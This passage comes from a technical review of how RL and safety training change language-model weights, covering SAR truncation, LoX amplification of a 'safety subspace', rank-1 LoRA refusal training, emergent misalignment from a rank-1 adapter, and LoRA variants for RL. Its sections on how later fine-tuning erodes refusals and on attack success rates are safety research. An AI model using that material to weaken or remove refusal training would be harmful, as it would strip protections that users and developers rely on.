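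The 0.37-point loss is a difference of two prompts out of IFEval's 541, with 498 passed instead of 500. *Olmo 3* found that IFEval scores vary between runs by a standard deviation of 0.88 points, or almost five prompts, so this test can't show whether SAR caused the loss.

IFEval is an easy test of this gain because some of the constraints in the RL prompts came from IFEval. IFBench would be a harder test because it uses constraints that the model didn't practise. RL raised the model's IFBench score from 34.4% to 68.1%, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a score after SAR.

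The improvement in programming is probably more than sampling noise, since *Olmo 3* reports a standard deviation of 0.29 points on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the full update contains directions through which different skills interfere. They support this by calling coding a held-out domain, but about 23,000 of the RL prompts were coding problems. Truncation without projection scored 68.24% on version 5, which accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

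### Merging a mathematics model with a coding model

If discarded directions cause interference, SAR should also help when developers combine separately trained models. Zhang and colleagues added a mathematics model's SAR update to a coding model with the same starting point. At 1.5 billion weights, the merged model scored 43.44% on AIME and 32.25% on LiveCodeBench, while the best single model scored 40.31% and 31.80%. At 14 billion weights, the merged model scored 74.38% and 63.40%, compared with 74.27% and 61.00%.

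SAR has a modest advantage over TIES, an established merging method that drops small changes and resolves conflicting signs. TIES scored 42.08% and 31.40% for the smaller model and 73.54% and 63.30% for the larger.

The control without projection scored only 36.25% on AIME at 1.5 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the projection makes merging work. But both of the control's AIME scores are identical to those of a different method, which averages the two full updates, and its coding score is identical to SAR's. These matches may come from a copying error, so the control is hard to rely on.

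### Fifty directions against one

SAR's IFEval result looks very different from the losses Ye and colleagues found in most of their rank-1 models, but the experiments differ in almost every relevant way.

| | Rank-1 extraction | SAR on OLMo-3.1-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Directions kept per matrix | 1 | About 50 in most matrices |
| Strength | Amplified to the size of the full update | As trained |
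| Projection | None | Onto the starting matrix's directions |
| Starting model's IFEval score | Probably known for one model, where RL added nothing | 80.6% or 82.3%, and RL added over 10 points |
| Instructions in the reward | Apparently not | Yes |
| Change in IFEval from full RL | −7.2 to +3.0 points | −0.4 points |

Nearly all the directions SAR keeps belong to the remainder, so the SAR result is compatible with Ye and colleagues' claim that the remainder matters for instruction-following. But the result is evidence against the long tail mattering, because this model followed instructions about as well after losing 99% of its update's directions.

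It is also what we would expect if amplification caused the losses in the rank-1 models, since SAR doesn't amplify anything. The reward may instead explain the difference. When RL rewards instruction-following, the strongest directions of the update probably help with it, but there is no particular reason to expect this after RL on mathematics alone.

Measuring IFEval at several values of k, with and without rescaling, would separate the effect of amplification from that of keeping fewer directions. If one direction at its trained strength kept most of the 10-point gain, the other fifty would be largely unnecessary for it. Zhang and colleagues varied k, but they chose it by AIME scores. Testing the role of the reward would require applying the same edit to a model trained only on mathematics and comparing its IFEval score with the starting model's.

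### Refusals remain untested

The SAR paper includes no refusal tests or other safety benchmarks in its main results or appendices. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think would be a good model to test, because *Olmo 3* reports that the model's safety improved greatly during RL.

| Test | Starting model | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Safe responses on HarmBench | 69.7% | 73.5% | 89.7% |
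| Refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts | 17.5% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Answers to harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 99.6% | 99.7% | 92.3% |

Safety wasn't one of the four named training domains, but the reward could have encouraged refusals indirectly, because another language model scored the chat responses and some of the chat prompts may have been harmful requests. The last row shows that the model also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless prompts.

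This update therefore contains a large gain in refusals, which most of the models in this debate lack. If the SAR version refused about 72% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, the leading 1% of directions would be enough for that gain. If it refused closer to 18%, the gain would depend on what SAR discards. Researchers could run this test using the starting and trained checkpoints, without further training.

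## Does safety training leave refusals in a separate spectral component?

The experiments on shortened RL updates did not test refusals, but several groups have decomposed the updates that safety training produces. If refusals have their own spectral component, meaning a set of singular directions that affects refusals and little else, it should be easiest to find in these updates. A few directions are enough to make a model reject the harmful requests in a standard test, but the evidence that those directions are separate from the model's other abilities is much weaker.

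### Three to six directions are enough

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained the pretrained model Llama 2 7B to be safer, using DPO on up to 65,600 examples. Subtracting the pretrained weights from the trained ones gives the alignment update, ΔW_align. They define the safety subspace as the span of this update's first k left singular vectors, U_k, and project a matrix M onto it as follows:

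$$\mathrm{Proj}_k(M)=U_kU_k^{\top}M$$

The projection, applied to ΔW_align itself, returns its k strongest pieces. Perin and colleagues added only these pieces to the pretrained model, at their trained strength, and measured the attack success rate. This is the share of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, for which a judge model gives the response the worst of five safety scores. The smallest k that brought the rate within one percentage point of the fully trained model's was six for the Llama model with the most safety training and three for the other models.

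These refusals come from the update, unlike most of the abilities that Ye and colleagues tested. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) rated the pretrained Llama 2 7B's average harmfulness on AdvBench at 4.27 out of 5, so the model had little tendency to refuse before safety training.

However, most of the alignment update's energy lies in a long tail of directions, as with RL on mathematics, even though the tail isn't needed to pass this test. In the Llama model with the most safety training, the first ten directions make up 39% of the update's norm on average, or about 15% of its energy.

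The test also passes models that change the subject or write nonsense instead of refusing, and Perin and colleagues don't report how useful the shortened models were. So the result shows that a few directions can stop a model from complying, but not that they contain everything the model learned from safety training.

### Making the safety directions stronger

Safety training often wears off when someone later fine-tunes the model, even on harmless data. LoX tries to prevent this by amplifying the safety subspace beforehand:

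$$W_{\mathrm{LoX}}=W_{\mathrm{base}}+\Delta W_{\mathrm{align}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\mathrm{align}})$$

With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the six leading directions have 2.25 times their trained strength. The table gives the attack success rate after further fine-tuning on four kinds of data.

| Later fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
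| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

The mathematics model lost only 0.6 points of accuracy on GSM8K. The protection was less reliable on a second harmful dataset, where LoX lowered the average rate from 84.3% to 42.3%, but the three runs gave 12%, 38% and 77%. For a Llama model with about a third as much safety training, LoX made the average on that dataset worse, raising it from 69.3% to 81.3%.

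The six leading directions influence much more than refusals, since amplifying them also made ordinary answers worse. Before any further fine-tuning, LoX lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and at α = 1.5 some answers became incoherent. Amplifying the whole update by the same factor of 2.25 lowered it more, to 1.53, so the leading directions are a better target than the full update. Ye and colleagues' amplified rank-1 models showed similar losses.

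### Does later fine-tuning attack the safety subspace?

Perin and colleagues propose that later fine-tuning harms safety by counteracting the leading directions of ΔW_align. Their evidence comes from two ratios:

$$R_{\mathrm{align}}=\frac{\lVert\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\mathrm{align}})\rVert_F}{\lVert\Delta W_{\mathrm{align}}\rVert_F},\qquad R_{\mathrm{ft}}=\frac{\lVert\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\mathrm{align}}+\Delta W_{\mathrm{ft}})\rVert_F}{\lVert\Delta W_{\mathrm{align}}+\Delta W_{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert_F}$$

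Here ΔW_ft is the later update. The second ratio was always lower than the first, and models whose ratio fell less tended to remain safer.

But adding any large, unrelated update would also lower the ratio, because it increases the denominator much more than the numerator. Suppose ΔW_ft is t times the size of ΔW_align and has no particular relation to the safety subspace, so that only a share q of its energy falls inside by chance. Then

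$$R_{\mathrm{ft}}^2\approx\frac{R_{\mathrm{align}}^2+t^2q}{1+t^2}$$

For the model with the most safety training, t = 1.5 reproduces the measured ratio at k = 10. The same value then closely predicts the other three.

| Directions in the subspace | R_align, measured | R_ft, measured | R_ft, predicted for an unrelated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 (fitted) |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
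| 500 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics therefore seems to have diluted the alignment update without specifically opposing its leading directions. Dilution could also explain why the ratio tracks safety. For the model with the least safety training, the fitted t is 2.4, presumably because less training produced a smaller alignment update. The same mathematics data then produced a larger change relative to that update, and the model lost more of its safety.

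This leaves the loss of refusals unexplained. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that if safety depended on a small, fixed subspace, unrelated fine-tuning should almost never harm it, because a random update in n dimensions puts on average only k/n of its energy into a k-dimensional subspace. Real fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction. Either a small change inside the subspace has a large effect, which a ratio of norms can't detect, or refusals also depend on weights outside it.

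### Teaching refusals with a rank-1 adapter

Another way to test how many directions refusals need is to limit the rank of the safety update from the start. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) did this in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 14B version. They trained both by SFT on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but weakened their reasoning, a loss known as the "safety tax".

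LoRA adapters of rank 4, applied only to the feed-forward matrices, largely avoided the loss in reasoning performance. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety as the share of responses to 310 prohibited requests that a judge model considered safe. For the smaller model, this share was about 0.03 lower with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The best LoRA checkpoints matched or slightly exceeded the original model on AIME24 and two programming tests and did slightly worse on GPQA. The larger model was about as safe with LoRA as with full fine-tuning and had a small loss in reasoning performance.

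They also tried ranks 1, 8 and 64 on the larger model. Reasoning scores hardly changed between rank 1 and rank 8 but were lower at rank 64, and safety was noticeably worse at rank 64 than at rank 4. They suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimise. A simpler explanation is that the rank-64 adapter may have learned less about refusing because it was scaled down more. They multiply each adapter by α/r and appear to have kept α at 16 throughout, which would make the multiplier 16 at rank 1 and 0.25 at rank 64.

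Full fine-tuning produced a very different kind of update. Its stable rank, another measure of effective rank, is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value:

$$r_{\mathrm{stable}}=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The full update's stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers, so its leading direction held only 1% to 2.5% of the energy. Since a rank-1 adapter also taught the model to refuse, most of the full update must have been unnecessary for refusals. That doesn't mean the full update's leading direction would work by itself.

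Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the safety tax, the loss of reasoning ability after safety training, to unnecessary directions in the full-rank update, but the size of the update may matter as much as its rank. They used the same learning rate for full fine-tuning and the low-rank adapter and don't compare the sizes of the resulting updates, so the full update may have been much larger. Testing a full-rank update of the same size as the adapter's would show whether low rank or small size protects reasoning.

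The training data may also have made refusals look simpler than they are. Every refusal in the dataset begins with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!" *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) identifies repeated opening words as one cause of gradients with a low stable rank. Training on harmful requests about any subject then pushes the model towards the same first tokens, and one direction may be enough to produce them, whereas more varied refusals might need more.

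### Why low rank can protect reasoning

An appendix to the LoRA study gives a mathematical reason why an adapter might preserve old abilities. It considers a single linear layer that has learned an old task, with ideal weights Θ_old, and is now learning a new one, with ideal weights Θ_new. The two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions. In the new task, the old task's directions contain only noise, so the best solution deletes what the layer stored there. Unlimited fine-tuning therefore ends at Θ_new and erases the old task.

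An adapter of rank r can't make all these changes. At its best solution, the layer's weights are

$$W=\Theta_{\mathrm{new}}^{(q)}+\left(\Theta_{\mathrm{old}}-\Theta_{\mathrm{old}}^{(r-q)}\right)$$

where a superscript (q) means the q strongest pieces of a matrix. The adapter spends q of its directions on learning the new task and the other r − q on deleting the strongest parts of the old one. If the new task needs one direction and the old task ten, a rank-1 adapter can learn the new task and leave all ten old directions intact. A rank-4 adapter learns the same direction and deletes three old ones, and full fine-tuning deletes all ten. This fits the decline in reasoning at higher ranks.

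However, the theorem assumes separation by starting with two tasks that have perpendicular inputs. It explains how a low rank can limit damage when two abilities are separate, but it can't show that refusals and reasoning are separate in a language model.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman therefore also measured the overlap between the safety update and the original reasoning model's weights, W_I. One of their four measures is the share of the safety update's norm that lies along the 16 strongest output directions of W_I:

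$$\frac{\lVert U_{16}U_{16}^{\top}\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}$$

The overlap was lower for LoRA than for full fine-tuning in most types of matrix, though sometimes only slightly. The paper calls these results preliminary. The comparison is also indirect, because W_I contains everything the model knows, including grammar and general facts. Comparing the safety update with the update from reasoning training would test more directly whether the two abilities overlap.

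A further experiment suggests that refusals aren't cleanly separated. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the parts of the adapter that lay along the 64 strongest input and output directions of W_I, the model became less safe, and they had to strengthen the rest of the adapter to compensate. The strengthened version did somewhat better than ordinary LoRA on AIME24 and GPQA, with mixed results on programming. Some of the learned refusal behaviour therefore depended on the reasoning model's strongest directions, though the model could still learn to refuse without them.

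### Do the safety directions also serve other abilities?

Ponkshe and colleagues tested directly whether safety can be separated from the rest of the alignment update, meaning the difference between a pretrained model and its aligned version. They decomposed this update for five pairs of models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful examples. If the leading directions of the alignment update were specific to safety, the update from harmful examples should depend on them much more than the update from mathematics problems.

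To measure this, they projected each new update onto the leading directions. As controls, they also projected it onto randomly chosen singular vectors of the alignment update and onto directions from a random matrix. In all three cases, the energy kept was about proportional to the number of directions, for both useful and harmful updates, so neither kind was concentrated in the alignment directions.

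But the leading directions affected behaviour more than the random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally, and so represent the model's general sensitivity. The next table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of each fine-tuning effect remained when the projection kept a quarter of the directions. The random figures are averages of the two controls.

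| Model | Mathematics gain: leading | Mathematics gain: random | Rise in harmfulness: leading | Rise in harmfulness: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 15% | 39% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 15% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

The two smallest models support the conclusion well, because the leading directions helped mathematics and harmfulness by similar amounts. In the other three, the leading directions beat random ones by 17 to 27 points on harmfulness and by at most 10 on mathematics. Those three models gained little accuracy from the mathematics training, so rounding a score by 0.01 can shift their mathematics percentages by about 10 points. "Equally" is therefore too strong for the larger models, and their leading directions may be somewhat more relevant to safety.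 But in two of the three, these directions also kept a substantial part of the mathematical gain, which a dedicated safety component wouldn't do.

Ponkshe and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the leading alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, without making the model any safer. A defence that filters later updates this way would therefore reduce usefulness about as much as harm.

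In a third test, they compared the directions of the updates with one another. Let Q₁ and Q₂ contain the leading left singular vectors of two updates, k₁ and k₂ of them. The overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

which equals 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Harmful training and alignment push refusals in opposite directions, so a shared safety subspace should make their updates overlap strongly. Instead, the harmful update always overlapped most with the mathematical one. The pattern was the same in a model that Ponkshe and colleagues had made safer with DPO.

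This third test is weaker than the projections. The harmful and mathematical updates both started from the same aligned checkpoint and used similar training settings, which could increase their overlap regardless of the data. The measure also ignores the right singular vectors, which determine which inputs activate each component. For example, two updates uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, with v₁ perpendicular to v₂, have an overlap of 1 because both move the output along u. Yet one may respond only to harmful requests and the other only to equations. Refusals could therefore be separate on the input side even when this test shows high overlap. LoX's definition of the safety subspace has the same limitation.

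Later work mostly supports the same conclusion. In two 2026 studies, refusals are low-rank but not in a separate component. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the gradients of safety training lie in a low-rank subspace, while those of mathematics and programming are spread over many more directions. The two sets of gradients conflict, so learning a useful task can undo part of the safety training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that refusal gradients are concentrated in a few directions, and that harmless requests resembling harmful ones are drawn into the same subspace.

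*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) compares the weights identified as important for safety using different datasets. It concludes that safety probably has no consistently identifiable region. It also suggests, plausibly, that safety is entangled with other abilities because a model has to recognize that a request is harmful before it can refuse it, and the same ability is useful for many other tasks.

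Two other studies concern where refusals sit in the network rather than in the spectrum. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) links refusals to the feed-forward matrices and the middle layers, which fits the success of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's feed-forward adapters. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) finds that freezing a fraction of the weights isn't enough to preserve safety. This isn't evidence against a low-rank safety update, since even a rank-1 update can change every weight.

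### A direction in activations is not a component of an update

Researchers have also linked refusals to a few directions in a model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a prompt. An activation direction is a single vector, whereas a component of a weight update links an input direction to an output direction in one particular matrix. The finding about activations therefore doesn't show that safety weights must be low-rank, though people often cite it as evidence that they are.

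An update with many equally strong components can still move activations along one direction. Suppose the update is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and all harmful requests give the layer the same input:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The activations for these requests all shift along one direction, although the update has two equal singular values and no leading component. An activation direction may not come from the update at all if the starting weights already produce it. *SafeEvo* (2026) relies on something similar when it looks for refusal circuits, the parts of the network involved in refusing, in a model that hasn't had safety training. It then confines the safety update to those circuits.

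The term "safety subspace" sometimes refers to a subspace of a model's activations rather than of the weight update. *LSSF* (2026), for example, builds its subspace from the singular vectors of a layer's activations. Concentration in activations may not be specific to safety, since *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) finds that the shifts caused by alignment are only modestly more concentrated than those for generic concepts.

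### One direction can change a lot of behaviour

A low-rank update doesn't necessarily have a narrow effect either. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) introduced a version that trains only a rank-1 LoRA adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses this set-up to re-examine how robust the phenomenon is, training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on advice about risky investments.

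A rank-1 update can have such broad effects because it affects every input that has a component along its input vector v. If v represents something common to most prompts, such as the start of an answer, a single direction can alter the model's behaviour on almost any subject. Rank limits the number of independent ways the matrix can change but not the number of situations in which the change matters.

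### Low-rank, separable and in the remainder

Refusals could therefore be low-rank without being separable, or separable without being low-rank, as they would be if an update used a thousand equally strong directions that respond only to harmful requests. LoX and the rank-1 adapters provide reasonable support for the claim that refusals are low-rank, at least for standard harmful requests and fairly uniform refusals. There is little support for the claim that refusals are separable, and the projection tests are evidence against its strict form.

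Neither would show that refusals sit in the remainder of an RL update, which is a third claim. If a developer trains a model for safety first and on mathematics afterwards, the final weights are

$$W=W_{\mathrm{pre}}+\Delta W_{\mathrm{safety}}+\Delta W_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

Reducing ΔW_RL to its rank-1 component does not change ΔW_safety, which is already part of the model that RL starts from. Even if refusals had a separate component, it would be in ΔW_safety. The edited model might still refuse less, because an amplified direction from ΔW_RL could interfere with that component.

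The third claim is more plausible when RL itself rewards refusals, as in Jia and colleagues' experiments, because ΔW_RL then contains a gain in safety. The alignment updates studied by Perin and colleagues suggest where in the spectrum that gain might lie. In those models, the rank-1 component at its trained strength didn't fully account for refusals. The rest of what made the models refuse lay in the next two to five directions, near the top of the spectrum and far from the long tail that makes up most of the remainder.

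## What happens when training is confined to a few directions?

A rank-1 adapter limits the update to rank 1 from the first step of training. In well-tuned runs on mathematics, RL with such an adapter works about as well as RL on all the weights. This doesn't confirm Cai and colleagues' rank-1 result, because the adapter may learn a different direction from the one the SVD extracts.

### Cutting afterwards or constraining from the start

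Suppose the update to a small weight matrix is diagonal, with entries a and b, and training minimises the loss (2a + b − 5)². Gradient descent from zero moves a twice as fast as b and stops at a = 2 and b = 1. The update then has singular values 2 and 1, and its rank-1 component is the part that contains a.

| Update | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rank-1 component at trained strength | 2 | 0 | 1 |
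| Rank-1 component, rescaled | 2.24 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Training that can change only a | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Training that can change only b | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Deleting b after training leaves a shortfall because a can no longer adjust. If the experimenter instead fixes b at zero from the start, training raises a to 2.5, which makes up for the missing b. Rescaling imitates this adjustment, but the factor comes from the size of the update, not from the loss. Here it closes only part of the gap, and in a real model it could just as well overshoot.

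The run in the last row also reaches zero loss, along a direction perpendicular to the one in the row above. When many updates solve a task, the constraint affects which one training finds, and we can't tell which from the score.

### RL through a rank-1 adapter

Thinking Machines trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model with RL on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. They chose Llama because recent Qwen models were pretrained partly on data meant to improve mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL added. They tried a range of learning rates for each condition, since a rate that suits full fine-tuning may not suit LoRA. At its best learning rate, LoRA matched the peak reward of full fine-tuning within the noise of RL training, even at rank 1.

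Thinking Machines then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder collection, with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. The learning curves for the different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical, and scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 showed a similar pattern. With both low-rank and full fine-tuning, the answers grew longer and the models began to backtrack and check their work. The results are presented as curves without margins of error, so the match means only that no gap is visible.

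The match depends on the settings. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, including in RL on MATH. The rank itself needed little adjustment because of the way LoRA scales the update:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}b_i a_i^{\top}$$

Here α is a constant, which Thinking Machines set to 32, and each bᵢaᵢᵀ is one direction of the adapter. All r terms have the same expected change at the first step. Dividing by r turns their sum into an average, so the expected size of the first update doesn't depend on the rank. Early in training, the curves for different ranks were so close that Thinking Machines worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank.

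### Where the match breaks down

Later tests of rank 1 gave conflicting results. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, used the same base model as Thinking Machines' DeepMath runs and trained it on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems.

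| Training | Yin and colleagues, mean of six tests | Kazakov and Javat, hard DeepMath problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | not given |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 34.5 | 79.3 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 37.8 | 76.2 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 36.6 | 77.3 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | not tested | 73.1 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | not tested | 4.7 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | not tested | 2.3 |
| Full | 38.8 | 77.3 |

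The means for Yin and colleagues are calculated from their six scores, because their printed averages are several points higher and don't match those scores. The rank-1 adapter shows no gain over the untrained model with either set of averages. In the printed set, both average 40.5, and full training reaches 44.9.

Yin and colleagues conclude that RL needs a minimum of "expressivity", which a rank-1 adapter lacks, but a learning rate that was too low is at least as likely an explanation for their result. They used 0.00001 for every method in the main comparison, and the other rates they tested were all lower. Thinking Machines found that adapters need a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also raised the mean score by only about two points, which makes it hard to distinguish the methods.

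Kazakov and Javat's rank-1 result agrees with Thinking Machines' findings. Its two-point lead over full training means little, because the score for full training varied between random seeds by a standard deviation of 7.6 points. The collapse at high rank must be a failure of optimisation, because a rank-128 adapter can express every update that a rank-1 adapter can. Kazakov and Javat attribute it to a combination of rank, batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. Their batches were small, with 64 answers to eight problems at each step, but larger batches didn't help. With 128 answers per step, even rank 64 fell to 8.7%, and to 8.6% with a second seed. Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse at rank 128.

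The high-rank adapters didn't spread their updates over many directions either. The rank-8 adapter used about 4.7 directions on average and the rank-256 adapter about 18, by an entropy-based measure of effective rank.

Kazakov and Javat also report two results that limit how far the match extends. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B stayed below 4% on the hard DeepMath problems with every kind of adapter tested, presumably because they solved too few problems to learn from the reward. On Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% and full training scored 19.1%. That comparison used one seed, so it doesn't establish that puzzles need a higher rank, but it is a reason not to assume that results from mathematics apply to other tasks.

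LoRA adapters of at least some ranks can support useful RL. *Tina* reports that 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA are competitive with other RL models built on the same base.

### Does the adapter find the rank-1 component?

Ye and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and compared it, layer by layer, with the rank-1 component of a fully trained model's update. They report an overall similarity near zero, though the output vectors of the two matrices were consistently closer to each other than the input vectors were.

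Both findings can be true together. Write the adapter as baᵀ, with output vector b and input vector a, and the rank-1 component as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The cosine similarity of the two matrices is then, apart from its sign,

$$\cos\theta_{\mathrm{out}}\cdot\cos\theta_{\mathrm{in}}$$

where θ_out is the angle between b and u₁, and θ_in is the angle between a and v₁. If the output vectors are 60° apart and the input vectors 89.5° apart, the similarity is 0.5 × 0.009, or about 0.004. The two matrices would push the output in partly the same direction, but for almost unrelated inputs.

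The near-zero figure may not be reliable. Ye and colleagues' printed formula multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and takes the norm of the result, whereas a cosine similarity adds up the products. Under the printed formula, two identical rank-1 matrices of size 3584 × 3584 with random-looking entries would have a similarity of only about 0.001. If Ye and colleagues used this formula, the similarity would have been near zero whatever the adapter had learned. The angles don't have this problem, but one angle can be smaller than another and still be large. The relevant baseline is about 89°, the typical angle between two random vectors with 3,584 entries.

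Ye and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the gradients of the adapter's two vectors. If x is the input to the layer and g is the error signal at its output, then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=\alpha\,g\,(x^{\top}a),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}=\alpha\,x\,(g^{\top}b)$$

The output vector b moves along g, and the input vector a moves along x. Ye and colleagues argue that RL mainly adjusts what the model is likely to say, so g points in consistent directions, while x varies widely with the context.

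LoRA's standard starting values offer a simpler explanation. The output vector b starts at zero, while the input vector a starts at random. If G is the average gradient of the full matrix, the first step of ordinary gradient descent moves b along Ga. When one piece of G, σuvᵀ, is much stronger than the rest, Ga is approximately σu(vᵀa), which points along u (or directly away from it) even though a is still random. But a can't line up with any particular direction until its updates outweigh its random starting values. In Thinking Machines' set-up, those values would range up to about 0.017 in a layer with 3,584 inputs. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam would need about 170 steps in a consistent direction to cancel the largest of them. The same asymmetry could therefore appear even if RL affected inputs and outputs in the same way. Starting b at random and a at zero would test this.

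It is also unclear how much similarity to expect between any two runs. Comparing the rank-1 components of two full runs that differ only in their random seed would provide a baseline. A difference in training data could also lower the similarity by itself. Ye and colleagues say in one place that the adapter's training data was the same as in their substitution experiment, and in another that it was a subset of OpenThoughts, a collection of reasoning problems.

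There is no reliable figure for how similar the adapter and the extracted component are, but equal mathematics scores are not evidence that they are the same direction. The losses on IFEval and SafetyBench in Ye and colleagues' rank-1 models also don't predict what a rank-1 adapter would lose, because the adapter is not amplified after training and the reward has shaped it at the same strength the model uses.

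### Adapters that start from the wrong place

A standard adapter starts with no effect on the model. PiSSA and MiLoRA, two variants designed for supervised fine-tuning, start with part of the pretrained matrix instead. PiSSA moves the r components with the largest singular values into the adapter and freezes the rest, and MiLoRA does the same with the r smallest. The model's initial behaviour doesn't change, because the adapter and the frozen part still add up to the original matrix.

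MiLoRA and PiSSA can both work well in SFT. *MiLoRA* (2024) reports average scores for its method 1.4 points above LoRA's and 4.3 above PiSSA's under its own settings, although PiSSA scored higher under the settings its inventors chose. In the RL experiments of Yin and colleagues, both methods made the model much worse. The printed average fell from 40.5 for the untrained model to 18.0 with MiLoRA and 0.2 with PiSSA.

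Zhu and colleagues argue that RL tends to change the weights in directions away from the strongest ones in the starting matrix. PiSSA pushes training towards those strongest directions, which is the usual explanation for its failure. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, PiSSA had no clear advantage over LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

The learning rate may explain much of this without any special property of RL. To first order, one step changes the adapter's product by

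$$d(BA)\approx(dB)\,A+B\,(dA)$$

so the same learning rate has a larger effect when B and A are large. In standard LoRA, B is zero and each row of A has a length of about 0.6. In PiSSA, a singular value of 25 gives the matching row of A and column of B a length of 5 each. Its first step would therefore be many times as large in that direction. A fair comparison needs a separate learning rate for each method.

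MiLoRA's failure is harder to explain, since it starts in the weak directions, where RL updates are supposed to tend to fall. Yin and colleagues suggest that its starting values are too close to zero to constrain training, so the gradient pulls the update back to the strong directions. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) disputes this. It measured an average starting norm of 5.11 for MiLoRA's adapters, which isn't close to zero, and ordinary LoRA remains stable despite starting at exactly zero.

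### GeoRA

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, designed a starting point for RL around the preference for weak directions. For each matrix W, it works as follows:

1. Approximate W by its strongest singular pieces and mark the 20% of positions where the approximation has the smallest entries.
2. Mark the 20% of positions where W itself has the smallest entries.
3. Copy W, but set every entry outside both groups to zero. Call the result W_Geo.
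4. Decompose W_Geo and build the adapter's B and A from its r strongest pieces.
5. Subtract the scaled adapter from W, freeze what is left, and train only B and A.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath, using rank-16 adapters. The mathematics scores below are averages over four benchmarks. The training did not include HumanEval, which tests programming, or MMLU.

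| Method | Qwen: maths | HumanEval | MMLU | Llama: maths | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 33.8 | 76.8 | 71.9 | 24.4 | 65.2 | 68.4 |
| LoRA | 31.4 | 81.1 | 75.7 | 21.7 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| PiSSA | 32.3 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 23.4 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| MiLoRA | 31.9 | 78.7 | 74.5 | 22.4 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
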